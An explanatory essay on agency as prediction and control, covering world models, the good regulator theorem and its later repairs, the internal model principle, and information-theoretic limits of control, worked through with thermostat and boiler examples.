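# Agency as prediction and control: how an agent's model of its environment shapes what it can influence

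## What does it mean to predict and control an environment?

In control engineering, artificial intelligence and much of philosophy, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of some outcome. People, animals and robots are the usual examples, and thermostats are a disputed one. Many accounts of agency explain how an agent acts by supposing that it has an internal model of the world, uses the model to predict what each available action would lead to, and chooses based on those predictions. If this is right, the quality of the model should matter a good deal to what the agent can bring about. But "model", "prediction" and "control" mean different things in different fields, and several distinct claims about how they are connected are often treated as one.

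The Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik gave the idea its best-known early form in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943). Craik suggested that people and animals carry in their heads a "small-scale model" of the world and of what they themselves could do in it, and can therefore test different responses before a situation arises. Craik meant "model" literally, as a physical system that works in the same way as the process it imitates, in the respects that matter at the time. Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers, looks nothing like the sea, but adds up oscillations so that their sum follows the water level. On Craik's hypothesis, thinking about a bridge is the same sort of process. The senses translate outside events into neural patterns, these patterns produce others, and the results are translated back into action, without anybody having to build the bridge and send a train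 over it. Craik also held that every such model must fail to match its object somewhere, because it is different from the object. According to *What are mental models?*, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had already described reasoning as mental experiment on a diagram in 1896.

In 1943, the year Craik's book appeared, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow published *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, one of the founding papers of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. The paper treated purposeful behaviour as behaviour under negative feedback, in which a system uses its remaining distance from a goal to correct its movement towards it. Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's unsuccessful attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. Artificial intelligence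 researchers later built programs that could learn a model of their environment. In 1990, Jürgen Schmidhuber used recurrent neural networks to model how an environment changes, and *Business World Model* (2026) places this work in the same history. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) traces the idea from Craik to Richard Sutton's Dyna, an architecture from around the same time as Schmidhuber's work that combined real experience, model learning, planning and action in one loop.

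### The loop in a heated room

For example, a room might have a heater, a thermometer, and a controller that switches the heater on or off. A door leads to a cold hallway, and somebody may have left it open. Every ten minutes, the controller receives a temperature reading, updates whatever it stores, and sets the heater. The room then warms or cools, which affects the next reading.

The standard formal description of such a loop is the partially observable Markov decision process. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) uses it to connect control engineering with machine learning. The *environment state* is a full description of the environment at one moment, which here includes the temperature of the air and the walls, the position of the door, and the weather outside. The *observation* is what reaches the sensors, in this case one number from the thermometer.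 The *transition function*, p(s′ | s, a), gives the probability of each next state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. The *policy* is the rule that determines the next action from what the agent has seen so far and its goal, if it has one. "Heat below 20 degrees, otherwise don't" is a simple policy that uses only the latest reading.

A *world model* is an approximation of the transition function, which an agent may hold as a separate component or encode in its policy. In practice, people use the term more loosely. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* reports no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict, and Zhu's own definition includes any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that helps with understanding, prediction or decisions. The narrower sense is the useful one for questions about control, because it concerns what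 follows from an action. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, model-based methods learn or use an explicit predictive model and plan with it, while model-free methods adjust the policy directly. Under the narrower definition, it is an open question whether a model-free policy nevertheless encodes a world model.

A *representation* is the set of distinctions between environment states that the agent's internal state preserves. A simple thermostat switch has two positions, so it preserves only one distinction, and it is in the same position at 12 degrees as at 17. A controller that stores only the latest temperature reading has different internal states for those two temperatures, but its state at 18 degrees is the same whether the door is open or shut. Ten more minutes of heating may be enough to reach 20 degrees if the door is shut,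 but the room may never get there if the door is open.

One remedy is to keep a *belief state*, a probability distribution over environment states given everything observed so far. Zhu describes the update in two steps. Suppose that the controller currently assigns probability 0.2 to the door being open. Its world model includes the habits of the household: an open door stays open for the next ten minutes with probability 0.9, and somebody opens a shut one with probability 0.15. The prediction step carries the belief forward:

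0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.30

Then the next reading comes in, and with the heater running the temperature has risen only slowly. Say that a slow rise has probability 0.8 when the door is open and 0.1 when it is shut. Bayes' rule gives

(0.30 × 0.8) / (0.30 × 0.8 + 0.70 × 0.1) = 0.24 / 0.31 ≈ 0.77

The controller has no sensor on the door, but its knowledge of how rooms warm up allowed it to raise its estimate that the door is open from 0.30 to 0.77. If the model had assigned a slow rise the same probability whether the door was open or closed, the reading would have left the estimate at 0.30.

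### Bits, and acting with or without them

Information theory can measure what the controller gained. The *entropy* of a variable X, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), is its uncertainty in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has 0. *Mutual information*, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), is the average amount by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. If a friend watches a fair coin and always reports the toss correctly, the report carries 1 bit about the toss. If the friend gets one toss in ten wrong, the report carries 0.53 bits, and if the friend guesses without looking, it carries 0. For the door, the entropy is 0.88 bits before the reading and averages 0.53 bits after the controller learns whether the rise was slow or fast. The thermometer does not measure the door directly, but it supplies about 0.35 bits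 of information about it.

Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, use mutual information to define two kinds of control. Let X be the state of the system before the controller acts and C the state of the controller. In *open-loop control*, I(X;C) = 0, so the action does not depend on the state, as with a boiler that runs on a timer. In *closed-loop control*, I(X;C) > 0. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, a tutorial on their work, calls the corresponding policies "blind" and "sighted".

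Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, a textbook chapter, compares open-loop and closed-loop control using a car's cruise control. Each degree of throttle adds 10 mph, and each 1% of uphill grade takes away 5 mph. To hold 65 mph, an open-loop controller divides by ten and fixes the throttle at 6.5 degrees. The car holds exactly 65 mph on a level road but slows to 60 on a 1% grade. A closed-loop controller sets the throttle to ten times the gap between the desired speed and the measured one. On a level road the car settles at about 64.4 mph, because the throttle opens only when there is a gap. A 1% grade then slows it by only about 0.05 mph, so feedback makes the car 101 times less sensitive to the hill.

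Feedback also makes mistakes about the engine matter less. If a degree of throttle really added only 9 mph, the open-loop car would run at 58.5, while the closed-loop car would lose less than a tenth of a mile per hour. So in this example the controller without a speedometer needs an accurate model (the figure of 10 mph per degree), while a rough one is enough for the controller with a speedometer. The example ignores how the car responds over time. Once those dynamics are included, the chapter warns, feedback that is too strong can make a system unstable, as when a public-address system squeals because it is turned up too far. A designer who does not understand the dynamics will find it much harder to choose a safe strength.

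### Influence and control

*Influence* is any causal effect that an agent's actions have on the environment, intended or not. *Control* is the kind of influence that reliably steers the environment towards a chosen outcome across varying conditions. For example, a heater influences relative humidity, which falls as the air warms, but does not control it, because the heater does not steer the humidity towards any particular level.

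*The contours of control* (Shepherd, 2013) shows why reliability matters with the case of Frankie, a hopeless batter who shuts his eyes, swings, and hits the home run he intended to hit. His swing caused the home run, but he had little or no control over it, since small changes in the pitch or in his swing would have produced a miss. Shepherd therefore measures control by the success rate over a large and sensibly chosen set of circumstances, relative to a standard of success. A darts player who hits the bullseye on 11 throws in 100, and comes within an inch of it on 46, has a success rate of 11% by the stricter standard and 46% by the looser one. Shepherd's account concerns intentions, which a heating controller presumably lacks, but the measure still applies if the setpoint takes the place of the intention. A decent controller set to 20 degrees will bring the room close to that temperature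 on nearly all of a hundred winter evenings. If the humidity, which varies with the weather and the cooking, comes out at a perfect 45% one evening, the heater has no more control over that than Frankie had over his home run.

Control also applies to particular variables, which may not be the ones people care about. The Pearson chapter describes how a thermostat near a roaring fireplace can read 68°F while a person in the study is cold. It also retells the story of a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory who was ordered to keep a reading below 300 degrees. He controlled the observation but not the state, holding the thermometer under the cold tap while the batch overheated.

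### Three claims about models

These terms let us separate three claims. The *constitutive claim* is that agency consists in model-based steering. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) adopt a version of it in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*. They hold that an agent must be able to build a world model, use it to predict the likely result of each available action, and reliably carry out the action with the highest expected utility. In their example, someone is deciding whether to walk to campus. If the chance of rain is 0.8, getting wet is worth −10 and the exercise is worth +5, walking scores 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3, and the person takes the bus if it scores higher. A thermostat makes no such comparison, so it doesn't qualify as an agent. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) also requires an "outcome model", which it attributes to an autonomous car but not to a thermostat,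 whose model is only implicit in its design. Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, goes further and describes an agent completely by a model of what it predicts and a model of what it prefers (*Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, 2024).

Other definitions of agency require much less. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) builds on a definition with four conditions, none of which mentions a model: a boundary, being the source of one's own actions, a goal, and outputs that adapt to inputs in pursuit of that goal. Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, attributes such disagreements to the different needs of different fields. For example, a slime mould finds the shortest path through a maze to food. A control theorist can treat it as a minimal agent, with setpoints and feedback, while a cognitive scientist may not call it an agent because it lacks memory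 systems and explicit goals. Experiments on slime moulds will not settle this disagreement, because the constitutive claim is in large part a proposal about how to use the word "agent". Adlam and colleagues themselves accept that different fields may need different concepts.

The *necessity claim* is that successful control requires a model, however one defines an agent. *Business World Model* finds this thesis across control theory, psychology and AI, where the required model is some internal structure that captures a system's regularities well enough to support prediction and counterfactuals. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's good regulator theorem of 1970 is the most cited argument for it. The claim is substantive only if "model" excludes something. An obvious candidate is a lookup table that lists an action for every input and predicts nothing. Adlam and colleagues reply that such a table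 could not work in a complex environment, because it would need an entry for every combination of weather, bus delays and goals. That is a good reason to expect models in agents of limited size, but it doesn't show that control without one is impossible.

The *bound claim* is that the quality of an agent's model limits how much the agent can control. Rosenblueth and colleagues made a version of this claim in 1943. They contrasted an amoeba, which follows the source it reacts to, with a cat, which runs to where the mouse is going to be. They argued that a bloodhound on a trail cannot predict its quarry's position in this way, because it can smell only where the trail is and not how the quarry moves over time. They also thought that the organisation of the nervous system limits prediction further, even in animals with good eyes. The strictest form of the claim, *representation-bound control*,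 is that an agent can reliably steer only what its internal state distinguishes and predicts.

Any of these claims can hold while another fails. If the constitutive claim is true, a thermostat is not an agent, but it may still keep a room at 20 degrees all winter. Unless its design counts as a model, the necessity claim is then false. If instead every successful controller contains a model, agency could still consist in something else that always occurs alongside one, such as the pursuit of a goal. Needing a model also does not mean that a better one always helps. If the heater cannot replace the heat that the house loses on the coldest night, no improvement to the model will keep the room warm. And a better model may improve control even where some control was possible without any model. In a power station, feedback alone can hold the steam pressure roughly steady, but demand for electricity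 follows a familiar daily cycle, and a boiler controller that receives a forecast of it can raise more steam before demand rises.

Prediction and control are also separable. Csaky (2026), in *Prediction and Empowerment*, proves that an agent can identify a hidden variable perfectly, however many bits it contains, and have no power over anything, like somebody who reads a weather station through a window. An agent can also determine many bits of the future while learning nothing about the hidden state. Csaky calls one way of doing this overwriting, and it is the most awkward case for representation-bound control. Suppose a lamp in another room has a remote "off" button. Whoever presses it can predict with certainty that the lamp will be off, because pressing the button ensures it, without ever finding out whether the lamp was on. Predicting by identification requires enough internal capacity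 to hold the hidden variable, whereas predicting by overwriting requires enough capacity to act. An agent can therefore control the lamp completely without knowing its present state, but the button is useful only if the agent, or the designer of the device that presses it, knows what it does.

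## Must a successful regulator model what it regulates?

The claim that successful control requires a model has several apparent counterexamples. The best known is the governor that James Watt added to the steam engine in 1788. The engine turns a spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a heavy ball. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and a linkage narrows the steam valve. When a heavier load slows the engine, the balls drop and the valve opens. In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), the philosopher Tim van Gelder compared this device with an imaginary governor that measures the speed, subtracts it from a target, calculates a valve setting and adjusts the valve to match. Watt's governor controls the speed without any of those steps, and van Gelder denied that it represents anything. William Bechtel replied that the angle of the arms stands in for the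 speed, because the speed affects the valve only through that angle. Bechtel is right if a representation is just a set of preserved distinctions. But the governor still seems to lack a world model, because nothing in it predicts what the engine will do next.

The neuroanatomist Valentino Braitenberg described even simpler machines in *Vehicles* (1984). One is a cart with two light sensors, each of which slows the wheel on its own side. A lamp on the left slows the left wheel more than the right, so the cart turns towards the lamp. It slows further as the light gets stronger, and stops in front of the lamp. The cart does this with only two wires and no memory, though an observer might suppose that it has a plan.

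Rodney Brooks's group at MIT built real robots along similar lines. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), Brooks argued that the world is its own best model because it is always up to date and complete, so a robot that senses it often enough doesn't need to keep a copy. One of the group's robots, Herbert, collected soft-drink cans from offices. Its arm started to reach when the wheels stopped turning, without any signal from a central program that the robot had reached a can. Its hand closed when something broke a beam between the fingers. *Feedback is central to agency*, an essay on adaptive systems, gives the example of a tree, which regrows lost limbs and sends its roots elsewhere when its water source shifts. As far as anyone knows, it does this without searching over possible plans.

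So a good deal of control is possible without prediction. A proof that good regulators need models must either require more than this kind of success or use a weaker definition of "model".

### What Conant and Ashby proved

The good regulator theorem comes from Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). One of the paper's examples is a hunter who shoots at a passing pheasant. The system S is the bird and the gun, the regulator R is the set of relevant variables in the hunter's brain, and the outcome Z is what happens to the shot. Disturbances such as the wind, the light and the angle of the bird's flight tend to spoil the outcome.

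Conant and Ashby consider three ways a regulator might succeed: by keeping every outcome within a set of good ones, by keeping the average squared error small, or by keeping the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z), small. They choose entropy, partly because it applies even when one can only sort outcomes into categories, such as the species of fish in a trawl. An optimal regulator, by this measure, makes the outcome as predictable as possible.

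The proof takes as given the probability p(S) of each system state and a function ψ that determines the outcome from the regulator's action and the system's state. A regulator is then a conditional distribution p(R|S), which assigns probabilities to actions for each state. For example, suppose that half of all nights are cold and half are mild, and that a boiler has two settings:

| | Boiler high | Boiler low |
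|---|---|---|
| Cold night | 20 degrees | 17 degrees |
| Mild night | 23 degrees | 20 degrees |

Suppose a regulator always chooses "low" on mild nights but tosses a coin to choose between "low" and "high" on cold ones. The room is at 20 degrees with probability 0.75 and at 17 with probability 0.25, so the entropy H(Z) is 0.81 bits. If the regulator chooses "high" on 90% of cold nights, the probabilities become 0.95 and 0.05, and the entropy falls to 0.29 bits. If it always chooses "high" on cold nights, the entropy is zero.

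The main lemma generalises this. Suppose that in some state a regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to one outcome and sometimes an action that leads to another. Moving probability from the less likely of these outcomes to the more likely one always lowers the entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. All the actions that an optimal regulator might take in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome.

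This still allows some randomness. If the house had two identical boilers, a regulator could toss a coin to decide which to run, and the temperature would be the same either way. Conant and Ashby regard this as unnecessary complexity. For each state, they give one of the equivalent actions probability 1, which leaves a function h from S to R. Their theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator is related to the system by such a function. They call the regulator a model of the system because its actions are the system's states "seen through a mapping".

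Conant and Ashby concluded that regulators must model what they regulate, and that the brain, as a regulator for its owner's survival, must model its environment. But they added that an optimal regulator need not be a model if it has needless randomness, and that if the system's statistics drift, the mapping from the system's states to the regulator's actions must change too.

### How much weaker the theorem is than its title

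A function from S to R can ignore S completely. If the house were so well insulated that the weather made no difference, the best regulator would choose the same setting every night, and this constant function would count as a model of the weather. John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, gives the opposite case, in which the regulator receives the state of a complicated system and passes it on unchanged. This identity function also counts as a model, although the regulator has not worked anything out. In their abstract, Conant and Ashby call the regulator "isomorphic" to the system, which suggests a shared structure, but they prove only that R is a function of S, and a function can map any number of states to the same output.

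Wentworth's other main complaint is that the proof in effect assumes the regulator has perfect information about the state of the system. Conant and Ashby begin with a regulator that gets information about the disturbances, but their proof is about p(R|S), which lets the designer choose a separate action for every possible state. The hunter would have to know exactly where the pheasant is and how fast it is flying. Most people would call estimating these things modelling, and the proof assumes that it has already happened.

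Low entropy is also an odd standard of success. In a comment on Wentworth's post, a reader imagined a city whose streets tend to fill with garbage. A regulator that tries to clean them will sometimes fail, so the outcome is uncertain. A regulator that does nothing always leaves the streets full of garbage, so it is better by Conant and Ashby's measure. Wentworth replied that one can choose the variable Z so that minimising its entropy amounts to maximising expected utility, but conceded that the 1970 proof does not cover this construction.

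The theorem is still a correct result about random variables, and it shows that a regulator gains nothing from randomising. But it isn't about prediction, and it doesn't conflict with the governor, the cart or the can-collecting robot, because it requires only a fixed rule from input to action.

### Regulators with partial information

Wentworth repairs the theorem in stages. He has the regulator receive data X instead of the state S itself, and maximise expected utility. For each value of X, the best action depends only on the posterior P(S|X), the regulator's beliefs about S after seeing X. If two values of X lead to the same posterior, the regulator faces the same decision problem, and choosing different actions would add needless complexity. The simplest optimal regulator therefore behaves as if it calculated the posterior and chose an action from that alone.

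Wentworth was not sure whether this also held for regulators that minimise entropy. Unlike a utility maximiser, an entropy minimiser cannot treat each value of X as a separate problem. In the boiler example, choosing "low" on every cold night and "high" on every mild one makes the temperature perfectly predictable for each kind of night, at 17 degrees on cold nights and 23 on mild ones. Over all nights, though, the temperature has an entropy of 1 bit.

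Harwood (2025) proved in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* that the result does carry over. In Harwood's version the regulator may see only part of the state, such as the first five of ten bits, and chance can affect both the state and the outcome. Suppose that for some observation the regulator takes one action with probability q and another with probability 1 − q, with the rest of its policy fixed. The overall distribution of outcomes is then a mixture of the distributions that would result from q = 1 and q = 0. Entropy is concave, so a mixture has at least as much entropy as the weighted average of its parts, and strictly more if the parts differ. At least one of the two pure choices is therefore always as good as mixing, and mixing is harmless only if both actions lead to the same distribution of outcomes. The same argument shows that the regulator has no reason to act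 differently on two observations with the same posterior.

Harwood stresses that all of these results constrain only which outputs a regulator gives for which inputs, not its internal structure. A lookup table with the right entries satisfies them as well as a machine that performs Bayesian inference. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo et al., 2025) proves a similarly modest result, that an observer can interpret any good regulator as having beliefs about its environment. A reader of Harwood's post objected that a room thermostat keeps to whatever temperature the user sets without modelling or learning anything, and that the theorem leaves out feedback and time. Harwood accepted that the setup was a toy model and could not offer a practical example that met all of the reader's objections.

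### When memory has to contain a belief

Wentworth's last version does constrain what is inside the regulator. The regulator first receives data X and stores a summary of it, M. It later receives more data, Y, and must choose its action using only M and Y. Wentworth describes Y as determining which "game" the regulator will play, because the best action can depend on the later data as well as on the state.

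Suppose a heating controller uses afternoon readings to estimate the probability p that the hallway door will be open all night. In the evening it receives the price of running an extra heater. Leaving the heater off costs 10 if the door is open and nothing if it is shut, so the controller should run the heater whenever 10p exceeds the price.

If the price is always 5, the controller only has to remember whether p is above 0.5, which takes one bit. It can treat afternoons that gave p = 0.62 and p = 0.77 the same way. But if the price might also be 7, the controller has to tell them apart. At that price, it should leave the heater off when p = 0.62, because the expected cost of doing so is 6.2, and turn it on when p = 0.77, because the expected cost of leaving it off is 7.7. If the price can be anything between 0 and 10, any two different values of p have different best actions at some price,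 so the memory must distinguish every value of p.

The memory should also contain nothing more than this. Two afternoons might have given quite different temperature readings but the same p. No price would ever make the difference matter, so a controller with the smallest adequate memory stores both afternoons in the same way. The possible contents of memory then correspond one to one with the possible posteriors. Wentworth's general result is that M must be equivalent to P(S|X), in whatever code the regulator happens to use, under four conditions:

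1. The regulator makes optimal decisions, in the sense of maximising expected utility.
2. Information arrives in more than one round, so that the regulator has to keep some of it until it acts.
3. Storing information is costly, and the regulator stores as little as it can without losing optimality.
4. The later data can select among enough games. For any two different posteriors, there is some value of Y for which the best action differs.

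These conditions explain fairly well why the counterexamples work without models. Braitenberg's cart responds to the light reaching it at that moment, so it has nothing to store. Brooks's advice to look at the world again instead of remembering it avoids the second condition, as long as the relevant part of the world is still in view when the robot acts. Watt's governor always plays the same game, holding one speed.

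The third condition matters in practice too. *Feedback is central to agency* considers an autonomous car that does not separate perception from planning. Such a car would have to store all its sensor data since it was first switched on, and search jointly over explanations of the data and plans of action. If the car instead keeps a belief about where the other vehicles are, it can discard most of the data.

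But the theorem puts a belief state in memory, not a world model in the sense of an approximate transition function. The afternoon controller has to store p, or something equivalent, but it doesn't have to model how rooms cool or how people use doors. That knowledge is still needed, but the theorem allows it to stay with the designer, who could have used it to work out in advance which readings should lead to which p.

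The conditions are also hard to meet, since real systems are rarely optimal and never store exactly the minimum. In the comments on Wentworth's post, readers applied the argument to neural networks, with the training data as X, the network's weights as M and a new input as Y. One noted that the training tasks might not separate every pair of posteriors, in which case the network would tend to keep whatever information had mattered to its performance so far. Wentworth thought this was basically right, but added that anyone applying the theorem to a particular network would need to decide carefully which part plays which role. Jonathan Richens and colleagues have since proved related theorems that do not depend on minimal memory, about agents that can reach many goals.

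### The internal model principle

Conant and Ashby concentrated on regulators that respond to the cause of a disturbance. They called regulation by error primitive and inferior, because something has to go wrong before the regulator responds. In their example, a cow's brain increases heat production when its blood cools, but normally the cow's skin detects cold air first, and the cow warms itself before its blood temperature falls. Most engineering control does work from errors, however, and control theorists have a separate theorem about it, the *internal model principle*, which is the best support for the claim that a regulator must model what it regulates.

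Suppose that x is the distance of some quantity from its target, u is the controller's action, and d is a constant disturbance:

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + d, with d = 1

A proportional controller applies a correction in proportion to the error, with u = −0.5x. The error stops changing when 0.5x = 1, so x settles at 2. With u = −kx the error settles at 1/k, so a larger k reduces it, but the loop becomes unstable once k reaches 2. No proportional controller can therefore get the error down to 0.5. As with the closed-loop cruise control, some error has to remain, because the controller applies no correction when x is zero.

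Now give the controller a memory m that accumulates a tenth of the error at each step:

m(t+1) = m(t) + 0.1x(t), with u(t) = −0.5x(t) − m(t)

The memory stops changing only when x = 0, and x can stay at zero only if m = d. Starting from zero, the two controllers behave as follows:

| Step | Error x, proportional control | Error x, with memory | Memory m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.65 | 0.25 |
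| 5 | 1.94 | 1.37 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 0.23 | 1.01 |
| 20 | 2.00 | −0.03 | 1.01 |

The error goes to zero and the memory m goes to 1, the size of the disturbance d, although the controller was not given the value of d. If d later changed to 3, m would move to 3. Engineers call this integral control. Conant and Ashby's complaint still partly applies, since the error has to grow before the memory can catch up, but no permanent error remains.

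Watt's governor is closer to the proportional controller. Under a heavier load the valve has to stay wider open, so the balls have to hang lower and the engine has to run a little slower than before. In *On Governors* (1868), the physicist James Clerk Maxwell called devices of this kind "moderators" and distinguished them from true governors, which keep adjusting the valve for as long as any error remains. Watt's governor therefore shows that useful control doesn't always need a model, but not that perfect control is possible without one.

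The memory m counts as a model because it follows the same rule as the disturbance when the error is zero. The disturbance follows d(t+1) = d(t), and once x = 0 the memory follows m(t+1) = m(t). Wonham (2018) proves the general result in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, using only sets and functions. Wonham calls the source of the disturbances and targets the *exosystem*. Under error feedback, the controller gets new information only when there is an error, so once regulation is perfect it has to run on its own. The exosystem is still running, and the controller can keep producing actions that match it only if its own dynamics reproduce those of the exosystem.

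Formally, there is a one-to-one map from states of the exosystem to states of the controller. Moving the exosystem forward one step and then applying the map gives the same result as applying the map and then moving the controller forward one step. The proof assumes that the whole system eventually settles into the regulated states from any starting point, that regulation is then perfect, that the controller works by error feedback, and that the exosystem's state is detectable from the controller. Wonham also shows that if perfect regulation survives a rich enough range of changes in the system's parameters, the controller must use error feedback.

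Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published the classical theorem in the mid-1970s, and Ruffini (2025) lists its assumptions in *The Algorithmic Regulator*. The plant (the thing under control) is linear, has finitely many state variables, and its laws do not change over time. The references and disturbances come from a linear exosystem that receives no input from the controller, and whose signals neither die away nor grow without limit. The closed loop is stable, the error goes to exactly zero, and one fixed controller achieves this for all plants close to the intended one. Under these assumptions, the controller must use feedback of the regulated variable and contain a copy of the exosystem's dynamics for each regulated output.

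The requirement that one controller work for many plants matters because a single known plant can be regulated without a memory. A designer who knew that d = 1 could use the memoryless rule u = −0.5x − 1, which brings the error to zero. But if the actuator wore out and delivered only 80% of each command, the error would settle at 0.5. The controller with a memory would still bring it to zero, with m at 1.25. So m encodes the action needed to cancel the disturbance, which equals d only if the actuator works as intended. *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience* (Bin, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes the internal model in general as a model of the input that keeps the error at zero.

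For nonlinear plants, the required correction can be harder to reproduce than the disturbance itself. If the plant responds to the square of a disturbance that oscillates at one frequency, for example, the correction must include a component at twice that frequency. Bin and colleagues recount how control theorists extended the internal model principle to such systems from the 1970s on, and they treat it as a general pattern for many theorems rather than as a single theorem. Biologists use the principle to decide what mechanisms to look for. Tau-Mu Yi and colleagues argued in 2000 that the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which swims towards food, uses integral feedback to adapt to a step change in the concentration of an attractant.

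The principle also bears on the bound claim, that the quality of a model limits the extent of control. An accumulator models a disturbance that stays constant. If d instead rises by 0.01 at every step, m must rise by the same amount, which happens only if x stays at 0.1. To remove this last error, the controller needs a second accumulator, which amounts to a model of steady growth. To cancel an oscillation exactly, it needs an oscillator of the same frequency. So a controller can cancel a disturbance completely only if it can generate the same kind of signal by itself. But a controller with the wrong model may still do rather well, and an error of 0.1 would be small enough for most purposes.

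Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, restate Wonham's abstract version with each assumption made explicit, and consider some of them hard to justify. One is that the controller runs independently of the plant whenever the system is in a target state. This fails in the ordinary case where there is noise and the target is a range, such as 19 to 21 degrees, because the controller has to keep reacting to the noise to stay within the range. They find it even harder to justify the assumption that, once the system has settled, each state of the environment goes with exactly one state of the whole system. Without it, they can still prove that the controller models the combination of environment, plant and controller, but not that it models the environment alone.

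### Measuring the model in bits

Ruffini's own theorem drops the requirements of linearity and perfect regulation. The world W and the regulator R are deterministic computer programs that exchange signals for a fixed number of steps, and the world produces an output string x, such as a temperature log. The measure of success is *Kolmogorov complexity*, K(x), the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. A log that reads 20 degrees all night has a very short program, while one that wanders with the weather needs a long one. Ruffini compares the output with the regulator on and off:

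Δ = K(output with R off) − K(output with R on)

R counts as a good regulator if Δ is positive. It counts as containing a model of W if the two programs share information, which Ruffini measures by

M(W:R) = K(W) + K(R) − K(W,R)

Ruffini defines having a model in terms of mutual algorithmic information, the number of bits saved by describing the programs for the regulator and the system together instead of separately. Unlike the internal model principle, this definition does not require the regulator to contain a working copy of anything. A simple on/off thermostat fails the stricter test because the temperature keeps cycling around the setpoint. Ruffini still regards it as having a very compressed model, which reflects that heating raises the temperature and that rooms warm up slowly.

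The theorem concerns what an observer should believe after seeing x. The observer starts with a prior that halves the probability of a program for each extra bit of length. After seeing x, the probability of a particular pair (W,R) is then roughly 2 to the power K(x) − K(W,R). The complexity of the world must be at least about that of the output with the regulator off, because anyone who has W can compute that output. Substituting this into the formula gives

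P((W,R) | x) ≤ C · 2^(M(W:R) − Δ)

where C is a constant. Suppose that switching on the regulator reduces the complexity of the output by 1,000 bits. A pair that shares no information then has a probability of at most C · 2^(−1000), while the limit for a pair that shares 990 bits is C · 2^(−10). Ruffini concludes that a large Δ makes it exponentially unlikely that the regulator shares little information with the world. Nobody can compute K exactly, but Ruffini suggests estimating Δ by running both logs through the same compression program and comparing the file sizes.

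The bound is correct for each pair, but the conclusion does not follow from it. The version published in *Entropy* in February 2026 makes the same inference. The probability that the regulator shares little information with the world is the sum of the probabilities of all the pairs for which this is true, and there may be an enormous number of them. Imagine a machine that prints 1,000 bits of noise unless somebody holds down a button, in which case it prints zeros. A regulator that always holds down the button makes Δ about 1,000. Its program is only a few bits long, so it cannot share more than a few bits with the machine. Each such machine is very improbable, because its program must specify its noise. But there are about 2^1000 of them, one for each possible string of noise, and their combined probability does not shrink as the string gets longer.

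Ruffini's appendix describes a similar case, a world that prints zeros if the regulator's first signals are zeros and a fixed incompressible string otherwise. Ruffini uses it to show that a single run can be simple by chance even when the world and the regulator share almost no information. The button shows that this can also happen without chance. Like the remote switch for the lamp, the button works even though the regulator contains no information about what it suppresses.

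## How much control does a bit of information buy?

Ruffini tried to infer from an orderly output that a regulator shares information with the world. A narrower inference, about only what a controller knows of a system's state when it acts, is sound. It rests on a limit that Touchette and Lloyd first stated in 2000 in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*. They described feedback control as "essentially a zero sum game", in which each bit of information a controller gathers lets it remove at most one more bit of entropy than it could have removed without that information. This description is nearly right, but it is misleading about how much control a single bit can provide.

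### The theorem and its proof

Let X be the state of the system before the controller acts, C the state of the controller, which determines the action, and X′ the state of the system afterwards. The controller's achievement is the fall in entropy, ΔH = H(X) − H(X′). Touchette and Lloyd prove that for any closed-loop controller

ΔH ≤ B + I(X;C)

The mutual information I(X;C) is the number of bits that the controller's state carries about the system's initial state. B, the open-loop term, is the largest fall in entropy that a controller could achieve without that information. For the remote "off" button, B is 1 bit, because pressing it makes a lamp that was equally likely to be on or off certain to be off. B is a maximum over all available actions and all possible probability distributions of the initial state, including distributions quite unlike the actual one.

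The proof treats a closed-loop controller as a collection of open-loop ones. Suppose that the controller is in state c. It will now take one particular action, and the system's state has the distribution p(x|c), which reflects whatever the controller has found out. An open-loop controller that always took this action, in a system that started with this distribution, would get exactly the same results. It could not reduce the entropy by more than B, so

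H(X | C = c) − H(X′ | C = c) ≤ B

This holds for every c, and therefore on average, which gives H(X|C) − H(X′|C) ≤ B. Somebody who does not know the controller's state is at least as uncertain about the result as somebody who does, so H(X′) ≥ H(X′|C). It follows that H(X′) ≥ H(X|C) − B, and subtracting both sides from H(X) gives

H(X) − H(X′) ≤ H(X) − H(X|C) + B

By definition, H(X) − H(X|C) is I(X;C), which completes the proof. B has to cover every starting distribution because what a controller learns could leave it facing any of them.

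The simplest example is a lamp in another room that works by a pull cord. Pulling the cord turns the lamp off if it was on, and on if it was off. Computer scientists call this operation a controlled-NOT, in which C = 0 leaves the bit X as it is and C = 1 flips it. If the lamp is equally likely to be on or off, pulling the cord without looking doesn't change those odds. B is 0 here, because swapping two states never makes the result more predictable. A controller that can see the lamp pulls the cord only when the lamp is on, so the lamp always ends up off, and one bit of information has removed one bit of entropy.

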